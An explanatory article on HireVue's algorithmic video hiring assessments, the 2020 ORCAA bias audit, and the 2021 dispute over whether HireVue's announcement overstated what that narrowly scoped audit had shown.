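# HireVue and the ORCAA audit: the 2021 dispute over what an algorithmic audit had shown

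## HireVue's video assessments and the criticism they drew, 2019–2020

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that lets employers interview job applicants by recorded video and optionally score the answers with an algorithm. On January 12, 2021, it published an algorithmic audit (an outside examination of an automated decision system) by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. HireVue quoted the auditors' finding that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, replied in a Fast Company article, reposted by Low (2021), that the audit covered one narrow use of the software and that HireVue's wording misled readers about the rest. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this.

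### How an assessment worked

Candidates on HireVue's video platform record answers to set questions, alone at a computer or phone, and a recruiter watches them afterwards. In 2014 the company launched an add-on that scored these interviews automatically, according to *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019), a Washington Post investigation.

Most HireVue customers did not use the automated scoring add-on. The company counted more than 700 customers in both 2019 and 2021, but Harwell said only that "more than 100" employers used automated scoring. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported Parker's estimate that about 20% of customers used it, or around 140. Company figures in The Daily Telegraph also suggest limited use, with a million interviews and more than 150,000 assessments delivered every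 90 days, or roughly one assessment for every seven interviews. Even so, the system had scored more than a million job seekers by late 2019.

A standard assessment took about half an hour. The candidate answered half a dozen questions on camera and, in some versions, played psychometric games, short app-style tasks used in place of a conventional aptitude test. Software then turned the recording into features, the measurable quantities from which a statistical model computes a score. The features came from the candidate's words, voice (its tone, for example) and facial muscle movements, such as a smile or a furrowed brow. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that one assessment could yield up to 500,000 data points. An undated HireVue help page says around 25,000. The two figures may refer to different stages of the processing, and a large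 count doesn't show that the data predict anything.

The model combined the features into scores for traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and the employer saw candidates grouped into high, medium and low tiers. Candidates did not see their scores. In an early statement on fair hiring, HireVue said the results were meant to support recruiters' decisions and that recruiters could still pursue someone in the bottom tier. Several employers told Harwell that they mostly looked at the candidates the system ranked best, and Hilton's head of recruitment said a recruiter rarely needed to go outside that group. Recruiters at such employers were therefore unlikely to consider a low-ranked applicant.

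HireVue sold two kinds of assessment, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference between them. For a custom assessment, HireVue built a model for one client to predict job outcomes such as sales or tenure. Loren Larsen, the chief technology officer, told Harwell that the client's current employees in the same job, from high achievers to low, took the assessment, and that HireVue matched their answers to their past performance, such as how well they had met sales quotas. A new candidate scored well if their answers resembled those of employees who had performed well.

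A pre-built assessment scored general competencies. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists eight: communication, team orientation, problem solving, willingness to learn, adaptability, dependability, drive for results and initiative, and cognitive ability. According to HireVue's help page, trained behavioral analysts rated several thousand recorded answers, and the interview models learned to reproduce their ratings. Employers could rank candidates by their competency scores.

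A custom model learns from the people a client has already hired, so if few of them are nonnative speakers, it has little data on how nonnative speakers succeed. A pre-built model reproduces its raters' mistakes, and even one that matches the raters perfectly may predict job performance poorly. Parker told SHRM, the association for human-resources professionals, that there were "thousands of customized models" at different companies and that they were not interchangeable, which was why he thought publishing the algorithms would be unhelpful. Those differences are also a reason to doubt that examining one assessment would reveal much about the others.

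### The criticism of 2019

HireVue had addressed bias before the heaviest criticism arrived. In February 2019, it announced an expert advisory board and five ethical principles, including commitments to "promote diversity and fairness" and to "validate and test continuously" (HireVue, 2019). The first four board members were Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a University of Utah computer scientist known for research on algorithmic bias; Sheryl Falk, a privacy lawyer; Michael Campion, a Purdue management professor and past president of the main US society for industrial psychology; and Ben Taylor, HireVue's former chief data scientist. The board's role was to advise, and the announcement gave it no stated power to hold back a product or publish its own findings.

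Harwell's investigation, published on October 22, 2019, brought the product to much wider public attention. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a New York research center, called the technology "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate". Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, made a more specific objection. She had recently led a review of more than 1,000 papers on whether faces show universal expressions of emotion and how well algorithms can read them. She and her colleagues found that software had become good at detecting facial movements but remained poor at working out what they meant. Barrett pointed out that people scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating hard or confused. A system that interpreted a scowl as bad temper would therefore mark down a sales applicant who was only concentrating.

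Larsen replied that the critics were uninformed about the psychology of work, and that human recruiters, who reject people over their shoes or their looks, were the "ultimate black box". The comparison has some merit, since human interviewers are inconsistent and the applicants they reject seldom learn why either. But it doesn't answer Barrett's objection that the face may carry little information about the trait in question, a problem that measuring every candidate's face the same way doesn't fix.

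About a dozen people who had taken the assessment told Harwell it felt alienating, and several others had refused to take it. Applicants did not know what would earn a high score, so they guessed, and advice about backdrops and eye contact circulated online. By then Illinois had passed a law, effective January 2020, requiring employers to explain such systems to applicants and get their consent. HireVue supported the law, but MIT Technology Review doubted it would achieve much, since many applicants would agree to almost anything rather than lose a chance at the job.

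HireVue also told Harwell that its expert advisers regularly reviewed its approach. It declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was "exploring the use of an independent auditor right now".

### EPIC's complaint and a resignation

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused the company of both.

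The deception charge concerned a single claim, that HireVue did not use facial recognition. Facial recognition ordinarily means identifying a person from their face. HireVue used facial analysis, in which facial features and movements contribute to a candidate's score. The company made this distinction in its early statement, where it denied using facial recognition and said in the next sentence that it used "expression recognition". EPIC answered that the commission's own definition of facial recognition was broader and included technologies that analyze a face to predict expression or emotion. HireVue's denial was wrong under that definition. It is less clear whether the denial deceived anyone, because the company had told readers of that statement what it did with their faces. But an applicant who saw only the denial could easily have thought that the software ignored the face altogether.

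In its unfairness charge, EPIC argued that the secret scoring of biometric data (measurements of face and voice) harmed applicants in ways they could not reasonably avoid, and that HireVue had not shown its results to be accurate, reliable or free of bias. EPIC judged the company against two sets of AI principles, including one that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, had adopted and the United States had endorsed. According to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019), EPIC wanted the commission to halt the automatic scoring and make the algorithms public.

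EPIC's complaint overstated how many companies used HireVue's assessments. EPIC wrote that 700 companies relied on them, but that was roughly the number using HireVue's video interviews, and only a fraction of those companies used the scoring. The error affects the scale of the alleged harm more than its nature.

The commission declined to comment to the Post. As far as the public record shows, it has never acted on the complaint or ruled on the allegations. EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, lists the filing but no investigation, order or settlement.

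HireVue also lost Venkatasubramanian, the member of its advisory board best known for work on algorithmic bias. VentureBeat reported that he resigned before the company decided to drop facial analysis, but gave neither a date nor a reason. HireVue's press release *Resumes, Robots & Racism*, dated March 21, 2019, still listed him as a panelist for a discussion of AI in hiring that the company sponsored, so he probably left between that spring and early 2020. The timing alone does not establish that he resigned in protest against facial analysis.

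### The end of facial analysis

HireVue stopped building visual features into new models in early 2020 (in March, according to SHRM). It removed them from older models at each model's annual review, a process ORCAA described as still under way in December 2020. So for most of 2020, and possibly into 2021, some candidates were still taking assessments that scored them partly on their faces. If every review happened on schedule, the last of these features would have been removed by about March 2021.

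HireVue gave two reasons for dropping facial analysis. The official one, in a press release (HireVue, 2021), was that advances in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had made candidates' words so much more predictive that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". The company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, gave the same explanation in a post on the company blog, *Industry leadership* (2021). Neither text mentioned the criticism. Parker was franker with reporters. He told Wired that facial analysis had added some value for customers, "but it wasn't worth the concern" (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021), and he told VentureBeat that negative news coverage had played a part. The two reasons are compatible, because a feature that adds little is easy to give up once it starts to damage the company's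 reputation, and HireVue might well have kept it without the outcry.

The contribution of nonverbal data to HireVue's assessments is harder to determine than the published figures suggest. In 2019 a HireVue executive said that 10% to 30% of a candidate's score could come from the face, and Mondragon gave Harwell a figure of up to 29%. In January 2021 Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The later figures seem to contradict the earlier ones, or to amount to an admission that the earlier claim was hype.

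The 2019 figures describe how much of the score came from the face, while the 2021 figures describe how much adding nonverbal data to the words improved the model's predictions. Facial data can account for much of a score but improve predictions little if it carries the same information as the words. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely".

A measure can carry substantial weight in a model yet add little to its predictive power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a language measure correlates 0.40 with job performance, a facial measure correlates 0.38 with it, and the two measures correlate 0.90 with each other. In the best-fitting linear model that uses both, the facial measure has about a quarter of the total weight. But adding it to language raises the share of the variation in performance that the model explains only from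 16.0% to 16.2%.

The figures differ in other ways too. Mondragon gave a maximum and Zuloaga a typical case, the language models had improved in between, and "nonverbal" may include tone of voice as well as the face. Kahn's article does not define "predictive power" either, so the 0.25% cannot be compared directly with the 0.2 points in the example.

The small number should not reassure anyone about the older models, because it is an average over many candidates, most of whose facial expressions roughly match their words. For candidates whose expressions do not match, perhaps because of a disability, a different cultural habit or a tendency to frown while thinking, a quarter of the score could decide the tier they landed in. Critics had been worried about these candidates.

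After HireVue dropped facial analysis, EPIC (2021) objected that the company would still analyze speech and intonation, which EPIC said posed similar privacy and discrimination risks. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors in the models and that the company was reviewing them for bias. HireVue has since narrowed the inputs further, and its science page now describes AI scoring of video answers as an analysis of the transcript.

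HireVue began phasing out facial analysis, the most criticized feature of its product, before the ORCAA audit. The audit therefore did not cause the change, although HireVue announced the two together. ORCAA did its work in April and May 2020, after the March change, and its report lists the status of the phase-out as "Began before audit". In its press release, HireVue also described the decision as one it had made independently.

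## What ORCAA examined and what it found, April–December 2020

Cathy O'Neil wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about the harm scoring algorithms can do, and founded ORCAA the same year to audit such systems. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, lists regulators, enforcement agencies and private companies among ORCAA's clients. HireVue hired ORCAA, which described its spring 2020 audit in an eight-page report dated December 15, 2020.

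### The use case

ORCAA audits an algorithm in one setting at a time. O'Neil's reason is that an algorithm causes harm as part of a working system, so an auditor has to know who uses it, on whom, and for what decision. The HireVue audit covered pre-built assessments that employers used to screen early-career applicants, including students on college campuses.

In the use that ORCAA audited, the software scored each applicant on the eight competencies, and the employer ranked applicants by those scores. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at everyone in between. The scores therefore decided this stage for applicants at both ends of the ranking, although HireVue had described them as support for recruiters' decisions.

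HireVue chose the use case, though ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one that would raise hard questions about fairness, because ORCAA had found that complex examples taught more. Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, later defended the narrow scope in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. He argued that auditors have to work in a particular context to understand its fairness problems, and that the remedy for a narrow audit is to audit other contexts too. This is a reasonable way to examine one product closely, but the results can't be applied to HireVue's other products without further work.

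### From interviews to a task list

ORCAA described the four-step audit as "an extended conversation" that it helped run and document. In the preparation step, ORCAA and HireVue defined the use case, and ORCAA read background documents that HireVue supplied.

ORCAA then interviewed people with a stake in the algorithm about how it could fail and how failure would affect them. Inside HireVue, it spoke to teams such as data science, industrial psychology, legal and product. Outside the company, Integrate Advisors spoke for neuro-atypical candidates, such as autistic people, and Jopwell and re:work spoke for minority candidates. ORCAA also interviewed one HireVue client and a researcher on AI fairness.

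Zuloaga told Kahn that the auditors sought out a striking range of people, including job seekers. ORCAA's list names organizations that represent candidates but no individual candidates. Integrate Advisors had worked with HireVue before the audit, reviewing its interview questions for wording that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand. That experience probably made the firm better informed but also less of an outsider.

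The third step was the ethical matrix, a grid with stakeholders along one side and their concerns along the other. In *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, O'Neil and colleagues credit the idea to the bioethicist Ben Mepham. One cell, for instance, might cover candidates with speech disorders whose answers the software cannot score. The auditors and the client go through the cells and decide which are most urgent. With HireVue, they looked for problems serious enough to stop the algorithm from working at all or to make a stakeholder reject it. The grid brings in failures that a developer checking only for accuracy might never consider, but its contents depend on whom the auditors ask. ORCAA did not publish HireVue's completed matrix, so readers cannot see which concerns ranked low.

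In the last step, ORCAA met HireVue's experts, reviewed documents on how the company built and tested its models, and turned the main concerns into task lists. The published lists contain 20 tasks. HireVue had finished or begun six before the audit and completed four more between the audit and the report. The other ten were still in progress or planned in December 2020.

### The test for bias

Stakeholders told ORCAA that systematic score differences between demographic groups would be a major fairness risk. Such differences can also create legal risk. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a hiring test with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group generally counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it with evidence of validity. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence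 of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group (EEOC, 2024).

HireVue's main measure was the adverse impact ratio, the pass rate of the lowest-passing group divided by that of the highest-passing group. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93, above the 0.8 threshold. In an invented example of a failing case, 60% of men and 42% of women pass, so the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

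A ratio can be misleading when few people have taken the test. HireVue therefore accepted a ratio above 0.8 only if the data covered at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It treated a ratio below 0.8 as inconclusive if the sample was small. It did the same if the ratio was slightly below 0.8 and two other measures indicated a small gap: an odds ratio between 0.7 and 1.4, and a Cohen's h (a standardized difference between two proportions) smaller than 0.2. These measures are useful when few candidates pass. If 20% of one group and 15.6% of another pass, the ratio is 0.78, but the gap is less than five percentage points and the odds ratio is 0.74.

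HireVue also asked whether chance could explain the gap. It used a z-test, which divides the difference between the two pass rates by the amount that such differences typically vary through chance alone:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the pass rate for both groups together. HireVue used a 5% significance level, so in a two-sided test a difference is significant when z is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96. In the invented failing case, z is 0.18 / 0.0447, or about 4.0, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large.

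Under its release rule, HireVue would not release an assessment if its adverse impact was both practically significant (judged mainly by the ratio) and statistically significant (judged by the z-test). The invented assessment would fail. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue would advise clients not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and would monitor it, adjust it or collect more data. ORCAA mentioned nothing that would stop a client from ignoring this advice.

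HireVue took two other precautions while building models. It sampled the training data so that people of different ages, races, genders, countries and types of job were well represented. It also checked each input for correlation with race, gender and age, and dropped those that were highly correlated with them and did little to predict the outcome. An input that was highly correlated with race but predicted the outcome well could therefore stay in the model, subject to the later tests on the scores.

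The release rule applied to the cut-off between candidates whom an employer disqualifies and those who proceed. But the employer in the audited use case set a second cut-off near the top of the ranking, and a model can pass at one cut-off and fail at the other. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If 70% of the higher-scoring group clear a cut-off, about 63% of the other group do too, a ratio of 0.90. If the cut-off is raised so that only 10% of the higher-scoring group clear it, about 6.9% of the other group do, a ratio of 0.69.

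HireVue had two checks that bear on this problem. It compared groups' average scores, and it used its own measure, "Ranking AI", to see whether a model tended to rank one group above another. ORCAA described these as ways to choose between models that had already shown no adverse impact, and gave no limits for either. Under the EEOC's guidelines on validity, which draw a similar distinction, evidence that justifies using a test on a pass/fail basis may not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

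ORCAA described HireVue's procedure in some detail but published no group pass rates, ratios or sample sizes from a real assessment. The 75% and 70% figures are only an illustration. Readers can judge whether the rule is sensible, but they have to rely on ORCAA's statement that the assessments satisfied it.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue made sure "every assessment" complied with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. The EEOC's guidelines expressly exclude age discrimination law, so HireVue did more than they required by testing for age. Complying with them is still a modest achievement. Engler told TechTarget that passing the four-fifths rule was a "bare-minimum check" and no guarantee against discrimination. Appel likewise warned that employers could "optimize to" the rule and discriminate right up to its limit.

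The rule's official standing has since weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office removed them from its regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind them too, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), although the ban on unjustified disparate impact would remain because Congress wrote it into statute.

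### Very short answers

The audit's most concrete finding concerned a safeguard that HireVue called thresholding. Before scoring a video, the company's software checked whether the answer contained enough material to score. If the clip was very short or the voice inaudible, the software set the application aside for a human. HireVue had introduced this step because it was concerned that scoring such thin answers by algorithm could put some groups at a disadvantage.

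About 5% of all videos fell into this group. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, and HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave disproportionately often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers to support accurate scoring, and then let the algorithm score such answers. ORCAA reported that this closed the gap in thresholding rates.

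ORCAA did not report how these candidates then scored, so there is no way to tell whether the change helped or hurt them. An algorithm that has learned to imitate human raters will presumably give "I don't know" a low mark. If so, HireVue removed a difference in who reached a human reviewer but may have created a difference in scores, which thresholding was supposed to prevent. The change could also have helped these candidates if the human reviewers had been harsher or slower than the algorithm.

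HireVue's bias test would probably not detect this problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4% of one group and 8% of another give very short answers, that all of them fail, and that 75% of everyone else passes in both groups. The overall pass rates are then 72% and 69%. Their ratio, 0.96, satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the algorithm rejected every candidate who gave a very short answer. HireVue was also considering follow-up prompts, such as asking these candidates to say more.

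### Accents, disability and candidates who drop out

The work on accents was unfinished. HireVue had compared the scores of native and nonnative English speakers, but ORCAA did not give the result, and the company had not yet looked at regional accents. It was also working with a transcription vendor to find out how accents affected scores. If a speech recognizer transcribes a word wrongly because of an accent, the scoring model receives the wrong word, and the applicant can lose marks even though the model does not respond to the accent itself. Accents could not affect the psychometric games. HireVue also made its language models less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, so that "soda" and "pop" would count alike, while keeping distinctions that matter at work, such as "client" and "customer".

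Bias against disabled candidates is harder to test for than gender or racial bias because employers often do not collect data on disability, and HireVue cannot easily infer it. The same applies to religion and national origin, and ORCAA called the work on all three "more exploratory". The remedies for disabled candidates therefore mostly concerned access. HireVue planned to tell applicants in advance what each task would require, such as tapping moving objects on a touchscreen, and to encourage them to discuss alternatives with the employer's diversity team before starting. The employer would decide what to offer. This arrangement helps candidates who know that a task will be a problem and are willing to disclose a disability to a prospective employer, but some will not be willing to do so.

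Stakeholders also worried about people who never finish an assessment. HireVue found "suggestive evidence" in its own records that some groups were more likely to quit partway, but it could not tell from its data who had declined to start. Zuloaga acknowledged to Kahn that this could leave a hidden selection bias in all the company's data.

Dropouts matter because pass rates can be equal among people who finish an assessment but unequal among everyone who starts it. If 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women finish and 60% of each group's finishers pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 1.0 among finishers. Among everyone who started, 54 men and 42 women passed, so the ratio is 0.78. Similarly, under the EEOC's guidelines, a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if an employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. HireVue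 was preparing to test encouraging messages during the assessment and planned to survey job seekers about their willingness to take one.

ORCAA also found that some candidates did not understand what the assessment was looking for or how it fit into the hiring process, though it acknowledged that this might be true of job hunting in general. HireVue already offered an explanatory video and a practice question. After the audit, it added a demonstration of the games and told candidates whether an algorithm was evaluating them. It also arranged free practice assessments through college career centers and planned a similar program, with feedback, at historically Black colleges.

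### ORCAA's conclusions and caveats

ORCAA concluded overall that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and posed no operational risks to the clients using them. It asked readers not to treat its areas of concern as "looming risks" or as failures to meet an agreed standard, since they came from listening to stakeholders in a field with few firm rules. That is a fair description of much of the list, including offering more practice games, which would improve the assessments rather than fix a fault. The overall verdict is harder to interpret because ORCAA did not say which advertised claims it had checked.

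ORCAA wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that its findings applied only to the use case it had considered. It excluded custom assessments and warned that the audited use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

ORCAA also considered validity only where it affected fairness. It concluded that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, while upholding fair hiring standards. This finding favors HireVue, but a model that reproduces those scores may still predict job performance poorly.

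HireVue commissioned a separate audit of the psychology behind its assessments from Landers Workforce Science and published an executive summary dated October 2020 (HireVue, 2021). According to HireVue, Landers met with the company's science team for 18 hours, reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents, and concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards for high-stakes assessments. HireVue did have validity examined, but the evidence on it has to come from the Landers audit and not from ORCAA's.

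ORCAA disclosed that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of the remediation steps without verifying them, so the claim that the short-answer gap was closed depends on HireVue's own account. ORCAA also relied on the company's assurances about data security, which it said was outside its expertise. ORCAA's account of the bias tests describes HireVue's procedures and does not mention any test that ORCAA ran itself. The auditors' access to data and models later became part of the dispute.

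The report ends by praising HireVue. ORCAA pointed out that an auditor can check the company's documented models and procedures in a way that is impossible with many hiring processes built on individual judgment. This is an advantage if the company gives auditors the access they need. ORCAA also noted that most companies never undertake an independent algorithmic audit and that nobody had required HireVue to. It gave the company credit for volunteering, which HireVue would have deserved even if the audit had gone badly, and took the decision and the work that followed as evidence that HireVue cared about fairness and was acting on it.

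## The January 2021 announcement and the dispute over it

HireVue announced the audit in a press release and a company blog post, both dated January 12, 2021. In both, HireVue told readers where to get ORCAA's report and quoted its main verdict, but changed the wording slightly and left out the auditors' caveats.

### How HireVue worded the result

| | Audit report | Press release | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
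| What passed | "The assessments" | "[HireVue] assessments" | "The HireVue assessments" |
| How typical the use case was | "not necessarily common or representative" | "a representative use case" | "a representative pre-built assessment" |
| How hard the use case was | ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" one | No mention | "a complex and challenging use case" |
| Breadth of the audit | "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" | No mention | No mention |
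| Custom assessments | Outside the audit | No mention | No mention |

In ORCAA's report, "The assessments" means the pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires named in its opening sentence. HireVue quoted this as "[HireVue] assessments", which covers every test the company sells, including custom ones. "[These pre-built] assessments" would have been accurate and hardly any longer. The brackets showed that the word was not ORCAA's, but in the blog post Zuloaga put "HireVue" inside the quotation marks without them, so readers would have taken the broader phrase for the auditors' own.

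This may have been carelessness. The post also gets the title of O'Neil's book wrong, and it alters a second quotation. ORCAA had written that clear legal standards such as the four-fifths rule are easier to audit, but that "much fairness work" is continual improvement and not a checklist. Zuloaga's version drops "much" and the clause about legal standards, which makes all fairness work sound like gradual improvement, although ORCAA had said that some of it has rules a company can pass or fail.

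The word "representative" probably misled readers more than either altered quotation. Both texts named the early-career use case, so a careful reader could see that ORCAA had examined one application of the software. But calling that case representative implied that a good result for it was also evidence about the other applications, and ORCAA had declined to vouch for that.

HireVue has a partial defense here. "Not necessarily" leaves the question open, and HireVue knew its own business better than the auditors did. Zuloaga's phrase, "representative pre-built assessment", could be true even if custom assessments are quite different. Zuloaga said the use case had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). But she gave no figures, and neither text identified this as HireVue's judgment rather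 than the auditors'. Engler later erred in the other direction, writing in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that the audit, by its own account, "was not representative".

The blog post also says O'Neil's team saw the use case as complex and challenging. ORCAA's report says only that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. A hard case would help HireVue's argument, because software that passes where the fairness questions are hardest will probably pass where they are easier. But that argument doesn't apply to custom assessments, which can pick up biases from a client's past hiring and performance ratings and are arguably the harder case.

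On the day of the announcement, Wired reported that, according to HireVue, the audit showed its software "does not harbor bias". That is stronger than anything in the release, and it is unclear whether HireVue or the reporter chose the words. By February 3, the trade press had reported one of the caveats. SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* reported that "the firm", which could mean either HireVue or ORCAA, had clarified that the audit was not comprehensive, though the same sentence still called the use case representative.

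### The charge of misrepresentation

Engler responded in a Fast Company article about two weeks after the announcement. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposted the article on January 27. Engler mainly objected that HireVue had used "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that the audit had broadly verified that its many assessments were free of bias. He did not set the announcement and the audit report side by side. He wrote that he had to agree not to share the report in any way in order to download it.

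Parker told VentureBeat that HireVue had not mischaracterized the results and that he was proud of them. HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report public, and that its press release had specified that the audit was only for a specific scenario. The release does name the scenario, but it does not say that the audit was limited to it, and it presents the scenario as representative.

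The complaint about partial quotation is the weaker part of Engler's charge. The release cuts ORCAA's sentence at a semicolon, but the omitted half, which the blog post quotes, also favored HireVue by saying that ORCAA found no operational risks for clients. The added company name, the word "representative" and the missing caveats did mislead readers, and the documents support Engler on these points. They do not show whether HireVue meant to mislead anyone.

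Engler also objected to how HireVue described its conduct. In the release, HireVue said it had "proactively" removed visual analysis from new assessments, although it did so after months of criticism and EPIC's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The company also took credit for its expert advisory board without mentioning that Venkatasubramanian had left it. Engler quoted an account that Venkatasubramanian "quit over [HireVue's] resistance to dropping video analysis" in 2019. If that account is right, it gives the reason for his departure, which VentureBeat's report did not. It would also make "proactively" hard to defend, since the company would have been resisting one of its own advisers the year before.

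### Who chose the narrow scope

Engler and HireVue gave conflicting accounts of why the audit covered so little. Engler wrote that ORCAA's report "makes it clear" that the auditors had proposed "more holistic examinations" of HireVue's algorithms. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, including one of its process in general, and that the auditors had wanted to concentrate on one application to keep the discussions concrete.

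The report fits Zuloaga's account better. ORCAA does not mention a proposal for a broader audit in the eight-page report. The closest passage is the advice to choose a challenging use case, which concerns the difficulty of the case, not how much of the business the audit should cover. ORCAA also usually audits one context at a time. Appel told TechTarget that the auditors had "worked hard to get to a use case" that they could explore exhaustively.

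ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue "to choose" which use case to audit, which implies that the company had the final say, while Zuloaga said that HireVue had worked with ORCAA on the choice. Most likely, ORCAA's method limited the audit to one use case and HireVue had a large say in which one. The documents do not show whether the two firms ever discussed a custom assessment or, if they did, who decided against it.

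HireVue promised more audits. The blog post said that they would "affirm the efficacy of our solutions", which assumed a favorable outcome before the audits had produced any results. Zuloaga told SHRM in February that several were under way, including one on adverse impact.

### The products that critics had attacked

According to Engler, the audit also failed to examine the assessments that had drawn the criticism, those that used facial analysis or predicted employees' performance. He was right about the performance predictions, because ORCAA excluded custom assessments. The audit was still relevant to some of the earlier criticism, because Harwell had also described software that scored traits such as "willingness to learn", one of the eight competencies in the pre-built assessments.

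ORCAA discussed the use of facial features as a concern that stakeholders had raised. Some worried that visual analysis would make candidates uncomfortable. Others worried that the software would disproportionately send candidates with head or face coverings to a human reviewer, and ORCAA was unsure whether human review would help or hurt them. The remedy it listed was the phase-out of visual analysis, which HireVue had already begun. ORCAA reported no test of how facial features had affected anyone's score, and it did not say whether the assessments it audited in April and May 2020 still used them.

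HireVue's general bias test would have caught a facial feature that lowered one racial group's pass rate far enough. Zuloaga told TechTarget that the modeling process penalized any input that caused adverse impact, whether from the face, voice or words. But HireVue often had no data on disability or religion, so the test would usually miss harm to candidates with facial paralysis or a religious head covering. These candidates had particular reason to worry about software that scored faces.

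HireVue separated the two announcements in its wording, introducing the end of visual analysis with "Independently" in the release and "Separately" in the blog post. A hurried reader could still have wrongly concluded that the auditors had cleared facial analysis, or that their findings had persuaded HireVue to drop it.

### Data, models and code

Engler warned that HireVue "can simply decline" to give an auditor access to its data and models, but he did not say that it had refused ORCAA anything. Frida Polli, the chief executive of Pymetrics, a rival hiring-software company, told TechTarget that the auditors had not had access to HireVue's code. She said that HireVue had just answered ORCAA's questions and that "nobody confirmed anything".

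Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access in any way, but that their approach had focused on how the algorithm affected stakeholders. A year later, she told HR Brew by email that ORCAA had asked for "multiple, specific analyses of the data and models" and that HireVue's science team had provided everything the auditors asked for (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022).

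The Markup found that ORCAA had not examined the code or training data for HireVue's algorithms, and VentureBeat found no analysis of either in the audit report. HR Brew contrasted ORCAA's method, which included trying out the games as a candidate would, with an audit of code. ORCAA did not record any refusal by HireVue.

These accounts are compatible if HireVue's scientists ran the analyses and ORCAA read the results. Appel's description of ORCAA's method allows for this. He told TechTarget that the firm turns stakeholders' concerns into "statistical tests or analytic questions that could be asked of the algorithm", which does not specify who runs the tests. In that case, HireVue would have made its data and models available, but nobody outside the company would have tested them. The surviving documents do not show whether ORCAA ever asked for the raw data or the code, so they can't confirm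 this.

HireVue was at fault if it withheld the data, whereas the auditors' method was weak if ORCAA never asked for it. Which of these happened matters less to the strength of the evidence. A company that calculates its own pass rates also decides which assessments and candidates to include and where to set the cut-off. An auditor with each candidate's score and demographic group could change those choices and see whether the result held, but one who receives only the finished analysis has to ask the company for every variation and trust the answer.

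Parker told TechTarget that code was not what mattered, because most of HireVue's number-crunching used readily available third-party technology. He said the important thing was to show how the company had thought through the effects on different stakeholders. He was right that reading code is a poor way to find bias, and even Polli said that the best way was "to look at what the output is". But this is a weak defense of the ORCAA audit, because the report does not mention any independent check of the output either.

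### The terms for reading the report

The press release carried a headline about HireVue's "commitment to transparent and ethical use of AI in hiring", but readers had to accept legal terms before they could download the audit. Engler called the terms a nondisclosure agreement, but HireVue disputed that they truly were one.

Zuloaga defended the terms to TechTarget, saying the report was HireVue's intellectual property and might reveal proprietary methods. She said anyone interested could read it, but the company did not want people to copy it or quote it "haphazardly". Whatever the right name for the agreement, her explanation largely confirms Engler's complaint, since HireVue let the public read the report but tried to control how people repeated it.

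The concern about proprietary methods has some basis, since the report gives the numerical thresholds in HireVue's bias test and mentions its in-house ranking measure. But ORCAA also noted that HireVue was writing a paper for a psychology journal on how it dealt with adverse impact, so the company was preparing to publish at least some of this material itself. The caveats about scope, which critics most needed to quote, contain no trade secrets.

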